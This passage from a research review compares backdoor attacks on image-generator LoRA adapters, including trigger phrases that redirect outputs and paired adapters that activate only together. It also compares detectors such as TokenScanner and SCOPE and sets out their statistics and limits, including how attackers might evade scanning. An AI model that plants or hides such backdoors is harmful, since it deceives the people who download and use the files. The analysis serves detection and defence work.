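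The attacker's main difficulty is that the victim has to load both files. If one in a hundred users of a base model chose the Signature and one in a hundred independently chose the Payload, only one in 10,000 would have both. A MasqLoRA adapter, by contrast, affects every user who types the trigger phrase. An attacker could improve the odds by publishing a character and a matching style and recommending them as a set. But victims would then get ordinary pictures from either file alone and strange ones from the two together, which would point them to the pair. *LoRango* assumes that users load the matching adapters together and does not estimate how often this would happen.

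## What the attack experiments show when compared

The teams that introduced these attacks mostly report that they work in more than nine images out of ten. When other teams reran some of them, they usually got lower figures. Lyu and colleagues reran three earlier attacks to compare them with MasqLoRA, and *LoRango* has a similar comparison that includes MasqLoRA. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared many backdoor attacks on image generators in a single benchmark. Their results are especially useful because they had no new attack of their own to promote. They presented the benchmark at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, but the figures below come from the first version, which they put online in February 2025.

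| Attack | Run by | Base model | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | Huang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | CLIP | 99.3% |
| Textual inversion | Lin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | ViT / GPT-4o | 76.3% / 88.7% |
| DreamBooth | Huang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | CLIP | 87% |
| DreamBooth | Lin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | ViT / GPT-4o | 43.3% / 51.3% |
| One of these two, version not stated | Lyu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5% |
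| One of these two, version not stated | *LoRango* | SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% |
| EvilEdit | Lyu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% |
| EvilEdit | *LoRango* | SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% |
| EvilEdit | Lin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | ViT / GPT-4o | 37.1% / 61.1% |
| BadT2I | Lyu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2% |
| BadT2I | *LoRango* | SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% |
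| MasqLoRA | Lyu and colleagues | SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% |
| MasqLoRA | *LoRango* | SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3% |

ViT is an image classifier. The same attack can differ by more than 60 percentage points between papers, as EvilEdit does.

### Two attacks under one name

The 99.3% in Huang and colleagues' own tests and the 82.5% in the MasqLoRA paper probably belong to different attacks, so the lower figure shouldn't be read as a failed replication. The 99.3% is for textual inversion. Lyu and colleagues' rerun was probably of DreamBooth, because they list 860 million parameters for it, which is the size of the whole denoiser. The rerun also made ordinary pictures worse. Its CLIP score on prompts without the trigger was 27.43, compared with 33.12 for the clean model. Textual inversion can't cause such a drop because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

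The SDXL rerun in *LoRango* also lowered the CLIP score, from 34.26 to 31.22, so it probably changed the weights too. Its listed size of 768 million parameters matches neither SDXL's denoiser, which has 2.57 billion, nor a new word vector, which has a few thousand at most. If both reruns used DreamBooth, they should be compared with the 87% average over the ten pairs in Huang and colleagues' main experiment. Both are within five points of that figure, so the apparent failure would largely disappear.

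### The judge

Lin and colleagues scored each attack with two judges, ViT and GPT-4o. Success rates were higher with GPT-4o for all three attacks in the table, by 12 points for textual inversion, 8 for DreamBooth and 24 for EvilEdit. DreamBooth's success rate was higher than EvilEdit's with ViT but lower with GPT-4o. A ten-point difference between two papers that used different judges is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

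Huang and colleagues used CLIP to judge their own tests. It was probably the most lenient judge, since it could count a malformed object as a success. This may explain part of the gap between their 99.3% success rate and the benchmark's 76.3% or 88.7%. The benchmark supports their main conclusion more strongly than that figure, because textual inversion beat DreamBooth by more than 30 points with both of the benchmark's judges.

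Lin and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion v2.0. They report identical success rates for textual inversion and another attack, which may be a copying error, so those results are weak evidence. The benchmark predates MasqLoRA, so it has no figures for that attack.

ASR also doesn't measure how strongly a picture changed. When *LoRango* moved its adapters from SDXL to RealVisXL, a fine-tuned version of SDXL, the ASR of the pair with a style target fell only from 98% to 96%. But movement towards the target, as measured by CLIP, fell by about half, from 0.037 to 0.019. Gemini may have counted fainter versions of the style as full successes.

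### Base model, trigger and settings

Some attacks may work less well on SDXL than on the older Stable Diffusion v1.5. EvilEdit is 25 points lower on SDXL and BadT2I is 21 points lower, but the customization attack is seven points higher. The base model can't be the only cause, because a different team ran the SDXL tests, with different adapted code and possibly different triggers and targets. *LoRango* warns that its baselines use different trigger protocols.

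A second measure suggests that the tasks differed. Lyu and colleagues' Semantic Manipulation Index divides an image's CLIP similarity to a description of the target by its similarity to a description of the original object, so a value above 1 means the image is closer to the target. In their tests it ranged from 1.32 to 1.43 for MasqLoRA and the three earlier attacks. *LoRango* reports only 1.03 to 1.15 for the same four. The attacks may have worked less well in the *LoRango* tests, but the index would also be lower for all four if the targets and original objects were more alike. EvilEdit scores slightly higher than MasqLoRA on this index on SDXL, 1.15 to 1.12, although its ASR is 17 points lower.

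MasqLoRA on SDXL allows the most direct comparison, because both teams used the same base model and the same judge. Lyu and colleagues' figure of 99.6% comes from 15,000 triggered images. The *LoRango* figure of 90.3% comes from 3,000, which gives it a margin of error of about one point. Chance differences between images therefore can't explain the gap, but differences between training runs might contribute to it. Two adapters trained with the same method can differ, and neither paper reports repeated training runs.

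The image generator's settings also affect ASR. *LoRango* tested its own attack with different values for guidance (how strongly the prompt steers the picture), resolution, adapter strength and the number of denoising steps. ASR ranged from 81% to 99% and was lowest at 30 steps. Different settings could therefore explain a gap like MasqLoRA's even if neither experiment was flawed.

Besides the CLIP score, two more of *LoRango*'s figures for MasqLoRA may not be new measurements. The FID is 1.00 higher than the original (16.79 against 15.79), and a measure of perceptual difference matches the original after rounding. *LoRango* did test MasqLoRA separately on SDXL, where 18 of 20 images showed the target, consistent with the 90.3%.

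### Damage to ordinary pictures

FID values are even harder to compare than success rates because they depend on the reference images. Lyu and colleagues compared the earlier attacks with the base model but compared MasqLoRA with a harmless LoRA. They call the second comparison stricter. It is the right way to judge whether a user could tell a backdoored adapter from a clean one, but it probably makes a low FID easier to get. An adapter trained on sports cars should draw different cars from the base model, and a harmless adapter trained on the same cars should differ in the same way. MasqLoRA's FID of 15.97 and EvilEdit's 16.31 therefore can't show which attack did less damage.

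In Huang and colleagues' tests, DreamBooth's average FID ranged from 67 to 95 depending on the object. Lyu and colleagues' rerun gave 28.46, and the rerun in *LoRango* gave 20.47. The lower figure may not mean less damage, because the MasqLoRA paper describes only a car prompt for this measure, whereas Huang and colleagues also tested objects unrelated to the trigger.

CLIP scores have a more consistent meaning, but *LoRango*'s figures for its own attack are hard to interpret. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the matching pair scored 33.82 for agreement with benign prompts, compared with about 30.5 for the harmless adapters. The attack is always active when both files are loaded, and it redirected 97.9% of the images. Redirected images should match the prompt less well, but the pair scored higher, and the paper doesn't explain why.

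### Newer generators

Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5 or SDXL, whose denoisers are U-Nets. *LoRango* also includes small tests on SD3, from Stability AI, and on FLUX.1-schnell, from Black Forest Labs. Both came out in 2024 and use transformers as denoisers.

| Attack | SDXL | SD3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA | 90% | 20% | 25% |
| *LoRango* | 100% | 95% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 images, so 80% means 16 successes. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

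[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. *LoRango* treats 80% as the threshold for passing, so the attack would have failed on FLUX if one more image had missed the target. About 250 images would have narrowed the interval to roughly five points either way.

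Twenty images are enough to show that the two attacks differed on these generators. The same formula gives an interval of 11% to 47% for MasqLoRA on FLUX, which doesn't overlap with *LoRango*'s. The sample is too small to tell whether MasqLoRA works better on FLUX than on SD3, because its rates of 25% and 20% differ by only one image. The intervals also assume that the images are independent, and they would be wider if several images came from closely related prompts.

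The low figures for MasqLoRA don't show that the newer generators resist attacks through a single adapter. *LoRango* doesn't describe how its researchers adapted MasqLoRA to these generators or how much they adjusted its settings. MasqLoRA works by moving the trigger's encoding in CLIP text encoders, but SD3 and FLUX also use the T5 text encoder. If the adaptation left T5 unchanged, the denoiser could still have received a good description of a car. The researchers knew their own attack much better, but they don't explain how they adapted it either, and they describe its mechanism only for the GEGLU blocks of U-Nets.

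### What the attacks cost

| Attack | Training pictures | Parameters trained | Training reported | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 4–6 | 768 (SD v1.5) | 2,000 steps | One V100 |
| DreamBooth | 4–6 | 860 million (SD v1.5) | 300 steps | One V100 |
| MasqLoRA | Not stated | 28 million (SD v1.5), 210 million (SDXL) | 25 epochs | Not stated |
| *LoRango* | Not stated | 8.2 million (SD v1.5), 12.8 million (SDXL) | Over 10,000 updates for some pairs | Not stated |

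The number of trained parameters is a poor measure of the work involved. Textual inversion trains about a million times fewer parameters than DreamBooth, but Huang and colleagues trained it for more steps. Papers also count parameters differently. Lyu and colleagues list 19.2 million for EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a count that can only cover part of the denoiser. *LoRango* lists 2.57 billion on SDXL, the same number as for the complete model.

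For an attacker who shares adapters, size relative to a harmless file matters more, because an unusually large adapter might attract attention. MasqLoRA has about two and a half times as many parameters as the harmless LoRA in the same study, but an ordinary adapter could be given the same rank. The *LoRango* adapters are only 9 to 10% larger than their harmless versions.

Huang and colleagues claim that an attacker can plant a backdoor in minutes. They don't report a measured time, but their hardware and step counts make the claim easy to check. Lyu and colleagues' claim that MasqLoRA needs "minimal resource overhead" is plausible for a small adapter, but they don't report the hardware, training time or number of pictures. Without the number of pictures, readers can't convert the 25 epochs (passes through the training data) into steps.

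Chen and colleagues provide better evidence, because they timed both of their PoisonLoRA attacks and neither took longer than 25 minutes. *LoRango* gives step counts but no hours. For two of its four targets, the preparation took 10,100 updates, in addition to 3,000 steps for the adapters' advertised functions. This is clearly more training than the DreamBooth attack's 300 steps, though one graphics card may be enough for both. Lin and colleagues recorded running times and numbers of images for the attacks in their benchmark on Nvidia A6000 cards, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from different machines.

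### From success rates to affected users

Since ASR counts only prompts with the trigger, the expected number of pictures showing the target also depends on how people use the adapter. It is

N · q · ASR

where N is the number of pictures that people make with the adapter and q is the share of their prompts that contain the trigger. Suppose people make a million pictures with a MasqLoRA adapter on SDXL. If one prompt in 1,000 contains "cool car", the original success rate predicts 996 pictures with the target, and *LoRango*'s lower figure predicts 903. If only one prompt in 100,000 contains the phrase, the two predictions are about ten and nine. The disagreement between the papers changes the result by a tenth, while the unknown share of prompts changes it a hundredfold.

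Neither Huang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues estimated q, though they could have counted phrases like "beautiful car" in a collection of real prompts. That count might be too low, because Liu and Zhang found that words similar to a trigger often set off the backdoor too. For a *LoRango* pair, q is the share of pictures that people make with both files loaded, which you couldn't measure from a collection of prompts.

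N depends on how many people download the adapter and how long they keep it. Someone who asks for a cool car and gets a cat may delete the adapter after one picture, but a small logo might go unnoticed for months. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring downloads, but the variants they uploaded benefited from the popularity of the original adapters, so their count is weak evidence of how many people would choose a new adapter from an unknown account.

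## Tests of methods that detect backdoored adapters

Some detectors check each prompt while the generator is running and block the picture if the prompt seems to contain a trigger. Others check a file before anyone uses it. Most published detectors for image generators check prompts, but a sharing site needs one that checks files, because many users run their downloads on computers the site doesn't control.

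A detector that checks prompts may find nothing wrong with a backdoored adapter until someone types the trigger. A MasqLoRA adapter that turns "cool car" into a cat still draws cars for "a red car" or "a car at night", so those prompts and pictures look normal. This is acceptable for a user who runs the detector on every prompt, since the trigger is present whenever the harm occurs. But showing that a file is safe this way would require trying the right phrase. CLIP's tokenizer has about 49,000 entries, which form 2.4 billion ordered pairs, and testing each pair with one picture per second would take 77 years. Lyu and colleagues reject prompt-level defences for auditing adapters because such exhaustive testing is impractical.

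### Detectors that judge prompts

Some of these detectors use the generator's internal values. *T2IShield* (2024) detects the "assimilation phenomenon", in which the cross-attention maps of a prompt's words take on a similar structure when the prompt contains a trigger. These maps show where in the picture each word has its effect. GrainPS compares the attention computation for a word with the word's meaning and flags inconsistencies. NaviT2I measures how strongly each word in the prompt changes the activity of the generator's neurons.

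Some detection methods need only the prompt and the finished picture. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alters the input several times and compares the resulting pictures. If they stay nearly the same, the prompt probably contains a trigger. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *BlackMirror* that this works only when the backdoor produces one fixed image. A backdoor that replaces cars with cats can produce a different cat each time, and its pictures then vary as much as ordinary ones.

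BlackMirror instead uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to list the objects in the image. It compares the list with the prompt and notes anything missing or unrequested. It then removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates new pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists. A tree the generator added by chance will usually disappear, while a cat caused by "cool car" should keep appearing. However, an adapter's advertised effect also persists, so BlackMirror's check for unrequested styles might flag a harmless oil-painting adapter.

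A newer method, described in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains a predictor on harmless prompts to forecast how the attention, the latent and the predicted noise will change from one denoising step to the next. A large forecasting error suggests a trigger, so the method doesn't need a list of suspicious signs. If the error at a step is at most η for harmless prompts and the backdoor shifts that step by δ, the error for a triggered prompt is at least δ − η. The two ranges are certain to be separate only if δ is more than twice η, so a backdoor that changes the process slightly could escape detection. The experiments include the MasqLoRA attack with the trigger "cool car".

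### How TokenScanner examines a file

Liu and Zhang designed TokenScanner, published in September 2026, to examine an adapter's weights without using a triggered prompt or generating pictures. It relies on the trace that a frequently repeated word leaves in the weights.

Consider the adapter's change ΔW to a key or value matrix in cross-attention. Suppose the trigger occurs in n training examples. In the i-th example its text vector is hᵢ, and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output, which gives the direction in which the output would have to move to raise the loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount proportional to δᵢhᵢᵀ. The trigger's vector depends somewhat on the rest of the caption, so it consists of a constant part h̄ and a variable part eᵢ. With a learning rate η, the n updates add up to

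ΔW ≈ −η Σ δᵢ(h̄ + eᵢ)ᵀ ≈ g h̄ᵀ, where g = −η Σ δᵢ

The second step drops the variable parts, on the assumption that they are small or don't add up in any consistent direction. For any word w with text vector h(w), the adapter then changes the layer's output by

ΔW h(w) ≈ g (h̄ · h(w))

The inner product h̄ · h(w) is large when w is the trigger or a word with a similar vector, and small for most other words. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can therefore look for it by running every word in the dictionary through ΔW and checking which ones produce the largest response.

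The derivation simplifies by treating ΔW as if training adjusted it directly, whereas LoRA training adjusts the two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. It also assumes that the gradients δᵢ don't cancel. More seriously, it applies equally to any word that is common in the training captions, including a harmless adapter's activation word, so TokenScanner needs harmless adapters for comparison.

#### From word scores to a verdict

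The program inserts each entry of the CLIP dictionary into four sentences, such as "a photo of {token}" and "a landscape containing {token}". For each cross-attention layer, it multiplies the length of the response in the key matrix by the length in the value matrix. The word's score is the median of these products over all layers and sentences. Multiplying the two lengths widens the gaps between scores, so a word whose response is five times as long in both matrices gets 25 times the score.

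The adapter's own score measures how concentrated the word scores are:

A = (sum of the 5 highest word scores) / (sum of the 20 highest word scores)

If all 20 words score the same, A is 0.25. If five of them score 10 and the other fifteen score 1, A is 50/65, or 0.77. Liu and Zhang use five words in the numerator because a trigger tends to raise the scores of neighbouring words too. They also tried the single highest word score, which detected every VillanDiffusion adapter. They rejected it because that score also grows with the amount of training data, and VillanDiffusion uses much more data than ordinary adapters, so the detector would partly have measured the size of the training set.

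For adapters that change the text encoder, TokenScanner also measures how far each word's encoding moves and uses the largest shift as a second score.

TokenScanner compares each adapter's scores with those of 200 reference adapters assumed to be harmless. It converts each score into a percentile among the references that change the same parts of the generator, and uses the higher percentile if there are two. It flags the adapter if that percentile is 90 or higher. This threshold largely determines the false-positive rate, since about a tenth of harmless adapters will reach it if they resemble the references.

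On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the scan takes 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the denoiser and 3.4 seconds for one that also changes the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model. It then returns the highest-scoring words as candidate triggers.

### The test on 1,680 adapters

Liu and Zhang trained 120 backdoored adapters for each of seven attack settings, 840 in all, and collected 840 popular public adapters from sharing sites. The settings were both scenarios of MasqLoRA, both kinds of PoisonLoRA, VillanDiffusion, and two versions of Rickrolling, an attack on the text encoder whose triggers are letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. One version of Rickrolling replaces the picture's content, and the other changes its style. Rickrolling originally altered a complete text encoder, so Liu and Zhang adapted it to LoRA.

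GrainPS and NaviT2I had a considerable advantage in these tests because each backdoored adapter received a prompt containing its real trigger, while TokenScanner used no prompt.

| Attack | GrainPS, trigger given | NaviT2I, trigger given | TokenScanner | Trigger among TokenScanner's top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | 94.17% | 96.67% | 100% | 99.17% |
| MasqLoRA, style | 85.83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
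| PoisonLoRA, common word | 3.33% | 1.67% | 95.83% | 98.33% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | 28.33% | 41.67% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 60.00% | 90.00% | 80.00% | 98.33% |
| Rickrolling, style | 63.33% | 91.67% | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, content | 84.17% | 90.00% | 100% | 100% |
| All backdoored adapters | 59.88% | 73.10% | 96.55% | 99.40% |
| Public adapters flagged | 18.45% | 26.07% | 10.95% | – |

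TokenScanner caught 811 of the 840 backdoored adapters. Of the 29 it missed, 24 used VillanDiffusion and five used PoisonLoRA with common words. TokenScanner also flagged 92 of the public adapters.

TokenScanner was better at ranking trigger words than at flagging backdoored files. For VillanDiffusion, the trigger was among the top five words in 98.33% of cases, although TokenScanner flagged only 80% of the files. A reviewer who tried the top five words for every file, flagged or not, could find some of the backdoors that the threshold misses. The trigger ranked first in 89.40% of all cases, but in only 74.17% for object adapters made with MasqLoRA. The activation word may have ranked first in some of the cases where the trigger didn't, although Liu and Zhang don't list the errors. They count a trigger of several tokens as found if any one of the tokens is found, which is fairly reasonable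 because they found that most fragments of a trigger also activate the backdoor.

#### Is it only recognizing how the adapters were made?

Liu and Zhang trained all the backdoored adapters, while other people made most of the harmless ones with their own data and settings. A detector could therefore score well by detecting the pair's training settings. To check for this, they trained 120 harmless adapters per attack setting with the same configurations but without the backdoor. They left out PoisonLoRA's secret keys, which an attacker adds by editing a finished adapter. TokenScanner flagged none of these controls.

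This is the best evidence that the scan responds to the backdoor. It also suggests that an activation word alone usually doesn't cause the scan to flag an adapter, at least under these training settings. With zero errors in 120, the true false-positive rate for one setting could still be as high as about 2.5%. The higher figure for public adapters, 10.95%, suggests that real adapters vary much more than laboratory ones, so the public figure is the relevant one for a site.

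### Prompt-level detectors on the same attacks

In an appendix, Liu and Zhang adapted their word scores to judge individual prompts and compared the result with other prompt-level detectors in 15 settings, covering attacks on both complete models and adapters. They tested each model with 500 triggered and 500 harmless prompts, and set each detector's threshold using 1,000 other harmless prompts. SET, the detector from *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), scales the cross-attention and classifies prompts by how the generator reacts. DAA-S, the better of two versions of a method from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tracks the attention maps over the denoising steps.

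| Triggered prompts detected | NaviT2I | SET | GrainPS | DAA-S | TokenScanner's prompt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonLoRA, common word | 4.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | 47.0% | 21.6% | 32.2% | 6.0% | 100% |
| MasqLoRA, object | 52.4% | 17.8% | 12.4% | 5.8% | 69.0% |
| MasqLoRA, style | 94.6% | 23.6% | 89.0% | 10.6% | 75.6% |
| Attack by Huang and colleagues | 100% | 32.6% | 37.8% | 29.6% | 100% |
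| Average over 15 settings | 68.1% | 52.2% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 95.9% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, average | 10.3% | 8.4% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

NaviT2I missed almost all of PoisonLoRA's common-word triggers in both comparisons. In the appendix, it flagged 4.2% of the triggered prompts and 7.6% of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. This may be because the backdoor changes little in the image. When "sportswear" adds a Nike logo, the image still shows sportswear and the rest of it still fits the prompt. A backdoor that replaces a car with a cat should disturb the generator's internal activity much more.

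Other figures differ between the two comparisons. GrainPS detected 94.17% of MasqLoRA's object backdoors in the main test but 12.4% of the triggered prompts in the appendix. Its detection rate for PoisonLoRA's common words rose from 3.33% to 35.0%. The main test used one prompt for each of 120 adapters, while the appendix used many prompts per model and set thresholds separately for each model. Liu and Zhang don't discuss the reversal, but it shows that the detection rate depends heavily on the threshold and the choice of prompts.

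GrainPS also did worse here than in the BlackMirror study. On Huang and colleagues' attack, Liu and Zhang report that 79.41% of the prompts GrainPS flagged contained a trigger (its precision), while Li and colleagues report 91.03%. Both figures could be correct because precision depends on the mix of prompts in the test, but a team promoting its own detector also has little reason to spend time tuning rival detectors. Neither of Liu and Zhang's comparisons includes UFID or BlackMirror, so we can't tell from their tests how well a method that examines only pictures would do on these adapters.

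TokenScanner's prompt version had its lowest results with MasqLoRA. Liu and Zhang explain that the harmless prompts contained the adapters' activation words, which also produce strong responses, so the trigger stands out less. This is expected from the derivation.

### Most flagged files would be harmless

A false-positive rate of 10.95% is a problem for a site if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, but if one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, a site that scanned 100,000 adapters would wrongly flag about 10,900 clean ones, while only 100 would have backdoors.

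| | Files | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 97 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 10,939 |
| Total | 100,000 | 11,036 |

Only 97 of the 11,036 flagged files, or 0.9%, would contain a backdoor. The general formula for this share is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of adapters with a backdoor, T is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. About one adapter in ten would have to be backdoored before half of the flagged files were. A stricter threshold helps little. At the 95th percentile of the reference adapters, TokenScanner detected 84.29% of the backdoored adapters and flagged 5.24% of the public ones, which would raise the share from 0.9% to 1.6%.

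A site therefore couldn't delete files based on the scan, but it could use the scan to choose which files to examine further. Testing five candidate words per file, with four pictures for each word, would take about 220,000 pictures for the 11,036 flagged files, or two and a half days on one machine at one second per picture. A person or program would then have to judge the pictures without knowing the target. BlackMirror might suit this step, because the scan would supply the suspicious words that a prompt-level detector otherwise has to wait for. Liu and Zhang recommend testing the candidates but don't measure how many false alarms this would remove.

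The false-positive figure is also accurate only if the public adapters were harmless. Liu and Zhang assumed this because the adapters were popular, and they describe no inspection of the 92 that TokenScanner flagged. Any backdoored file among the 92 would be a correct detection that they counted as an error. If backdoors are as rare as in the example, the 840 files would contain fewer than one on average, and the error in the rate would be negligible. But the test isn't evidence that backdoors are rare, since Liu and Zhang assumed the files had none. Popular files may also differ from the much larger number of obscure uploads that a site would have to scan.

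### Probing suspicious phrases

Lyu and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which they call "Systematic Semantic Probing". A reviewer chooses pairs of related phrases, such as "car" and "cool car", and measures how similarly the generator represents them with and without the adapter loaded. Ordinary training should change the similarity slightly, while a MasqLoRA backdoor should reduce it sharply, because the attack moves the trigger's encoding towards the target's.

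Their experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.5 found such a collapse for the word "cool" in both the text encoder and the denoiser, while a harmless adapter stayed close to the base model. They report no detection rate, threshold or false-positive rate, so the experiment shows that the collapse occurs in one example, but not that a site could rely on it to detect backdoored adapters.

The probe also works only if the reviewer includes the trigger phrase. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer common words, so they would concentrate on those that people use with the adapter's main subject. That is reasonable for a trigger like "cool car" but would miss a secret key like "pwd=123". PoisonLoRA and VillanDiffusion also leave the text encoder unchanged, so comparing its encodings would show no difference, and the probe would depend entirely on the measurement in the denoiser. TokenScanner avoids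 guessing the trigger by covering the whole dictionary, at least for single tokens.

### Recovering hidden activation words

An uploader can also hide an adapter's purpose, for example by labeling one that generates images of a real person as a general portrait adapter. *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark* (Sharma, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for the words that make a LoRA produce what it has learned. According to Liu and Zhang, the search takes a lot of computation because it generates images repeatedly, and it is meant to find hidden concepts, not backdoors.

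Sharma is also one of the researchers behind SCOPE, a later method that does most of its search without generating pictures. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, start from the formula

‖ΔW h‖² = Σ σⱼ² (vⱼ · h)²

Here the vectors vⱼ are the input directions to which the weight change responds, and each σⱼ is the strength of the response. If ΔW had the form g h̄ᵀ from TokenScanner's derivation, the only such direction would be that of h̄. SCOPE takes the two strongest directions in each layer and searches for combinations of words whose text vectors align with them. It then generates pictures only for a shortlist, with and without the adapter. It chooses a prompt whose pictures are consistent with one another, resemble those from other shortlisted prompts and differ from the base model's.

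The prompts SCOPE finds can look odd. The best one for an adapter trained on Brad Pitt contained fragments such as "braddepitt". To measure success, Qiu and colleagues compared the CLIP features of the resulting pictures with those of pictures made with the real activation word. The distance is zero for identical features, and they set 0.3 as the limit for a match. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, SCOPE's average distance was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that also started without knowing the concept. When SCOPE used random directions instead of the strongest ones, the distance rose to 0.334, so the weights do contain information about the concept.

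Meaningless activation words made the search harder. In matched pairs of adapters, replacing a readable name with a meaningless string roughly doubled the average distance, from 0.129 to 0.252. Pictures of the hidden person usually still met the 0.3 limit for being recognizable.

*What Lurks Within?* (2025) presents a related tool that checks whether a model has learned a concept the reviewer names in advance. It suits a site with a list of people or symbols to look for. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, it was correct in 95.1% of cases and SCOPE in 98.0%, though each adapter was tested against only one wrong concept.

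SCOPE searches for the main thing an adapter has learned, not for backdoors. In a MasqLoRA adapter, most of the training pictures show the advertised car, so the search could correctly return "car" and miss the trigger, "cool car". Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search isn't evidence that an adapter is harmless.

### Attackers who adapt, and files the scans don't cover

Liu and Zhang trained the backdoored adapters with the default settings from the original attack papers. They don't report a test against an attacker who knows about TokenScanner and tries to avoid it. They found that a trigger usually falls in the ranking when fewer training captions contain it, so the high detection rates may depend on the default settings. A rarer trigger should also be harder for the adapter to learn. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one or two target pictures among six had almost no effect.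 Nobody has measured whether an attacker could find a setting that avoids detection without disabling the backdoor.

Qiu and colleagues tested SCOPE against a hypothetical uploader who knows that the search follows the strongest directions and trains the adapter to spread its weight change over more of them. This lowered their measure of concentration by 89.8%, and 86.2% of the adapters could still draw their subject. SCOPE failed to reveal the subject in only 4.0% of those. The result is encouraging, but the test covers one fixed way of hiding, by an uploader who doesn't know the search's exact settings. It also concerns an adapter's main subject, so the result can't be assumed to hold for TokenScanner or for a secondary trigger.

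Both methods have mostly been tested on older generators. TokenScanner's main results are all for the Stable Diffusion v1.5 family. In small additional tests on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, which have transformer denoisers, TokenScanner detected every backdoor except those with the trigger "pass=9071". That trigger raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the five highest no longer stood out. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored full detection, but Liu and Zhang chose that comparison after seeing the failure, which a reviewer checking an unknown file couldn't do. SCOPE's tests cover Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, and its search uses only short English words in plain Latin characters.

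A site would also need reference adapters for every generator and every type of adapter. Liu and Zhang found few public adapters that change only the text encoder, so they trained 60 themselves.

The scan can't check a textual inversion file, because the file leaves all the weights unchanged. Detecting a trigger like the one in THEMIS, which is hidden in the way a learned vector combines with other words, would need a different kind of test. TokenScanner may not work on adapters merged from several others, because its score depends on a few words standing out and a merged adapter may respond strongly to many. Liu and Zhang report no results for merged adapters, and Qiu and colleagues list them among the cases they didn't test.

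The paired adapters from *LoRango* are even harder to detect because their trigger is the presence of another file. No word in the dictionary should stand out as the trigger, and TokenScanner reads the key and value matrices, while the mechanism described for the pair is in a different part of the denoiser. Prompt-level detectors that learn what is normal from harmless prompts would also have trouble, because almost every prompt produces a redirected picture when both files are loaded. A method that compares pictures with prompts has a better chance of detecting the pair. None of the detection studies reports a test on such a pair.

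### Can a backdoored adapter be repaired?

A user who learns that an adapter has a backdoor can delete the adapter. Repair would be useful mainly when the file is hard to replace or its weights are already part of a merged checkpoint.

Most defences for image generators change the prompt and leave the backdoor in the file, so the next person who downloads the file also gets the backdoor. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes altering characters or words in the prompt so that the trigger no longer matches, and calls this highly effective. *PEPPER* (2025) found that backdoors survive simple replacement with synonyms, and synonyms also set off the trigger in the THEMIS experiments. *PEPPER* instead rewrites the whole prompt into a longer one that differs in wording but should describe a similar picture.

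*T2IShield* also includes a step to locate the trigger and weaken its effect. Its experiments used two earlier attacks on image generators, not the newer adapter attacks. None of the studies discussed here reports removing a backdoor from an image LoRA and then testing the repaired file.

The closest test on adapters is *LoRA-Patch*, which concerns language models. It measures a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity for harmful and for harmless requests. While the model runs, a small patch pushes its activity back towards the direction found in the clean base model. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 74–78% to 39–50%, depending on the model. The backdoor still worked in many cases, and the patch doesn't change the adapter file. Stable Diffusion's denoiser isn't trained to refuse requests, so the method has no direct equivalent for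 image adapters.

TokenScanner's derivation suggests one possible repair. Once a reviewer knows the trigger and its text vector, scaled to length one as ĥ, they could replace each key and value update by

ΔW′ = ΔW(I − ĥĥᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. Then ΔW′ĥ = 0, so these layers would treat that vector as the base model does, while vectors at right angles to it would keep their full effect. The trigger's vector changes with the rest of the prompt, however, and its neighbours can activate the backdoor too, so removing one direction might not be enough. Removing many directions could damage the adapter's advertised function. The edit also wouldn't undo changes to the text encoder, which MasqLoRA relies on. Liu and Zhang don't test a repair of this kind.

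## What is known about Civitai, Hugging Face and real cases

Researchers made all the backdoored files in the experiments described so far. It is harder to establish whether anyone has published one to deceive the public. The answer depends partly on how the sharing sites work and which harms their checks can detect.

### How adapters reach users

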